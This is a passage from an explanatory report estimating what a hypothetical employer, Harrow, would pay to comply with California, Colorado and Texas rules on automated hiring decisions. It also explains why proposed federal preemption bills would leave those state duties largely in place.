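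California's own duties would cost more. Harrow would have to review its risk assessment at least every three years, and within 45 days of any material change. From April 2028, an executive would have to confirm each year, under penalty of perjury, that the company had completed its assessments, according to the law firm Coblentz. If Harrow's costs matched the state's figure for a typical business, it would pay $20,431 a year, or about $51 per employee. The written assessment could also help in Texas, where following a recognised framework for managing AI risk gives a company a defence.

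Harrow could avoid part of this by having trained recruiters read every file before rejecting anyone. That would probably take it outside California's rules on automated decisions, though not necessarily outside Colorado's act.

Waiting for Congress would probably not have saved Harrow anything. eWeek's *AI Regulation Preemption Bill Could Reshape Enterprise Compliance* (2026) says the June draft of the Great American AI Act would have left state rules on the use of AI in place. Epstein Becker Green's *Workplace AI Regulation in 2026* (2026) told employers that state laws on AI at work would very likely survive it. The FRONTIER Act would preempt even less. If either bill had become law, Harrow would still have owed nearly everything in the table.
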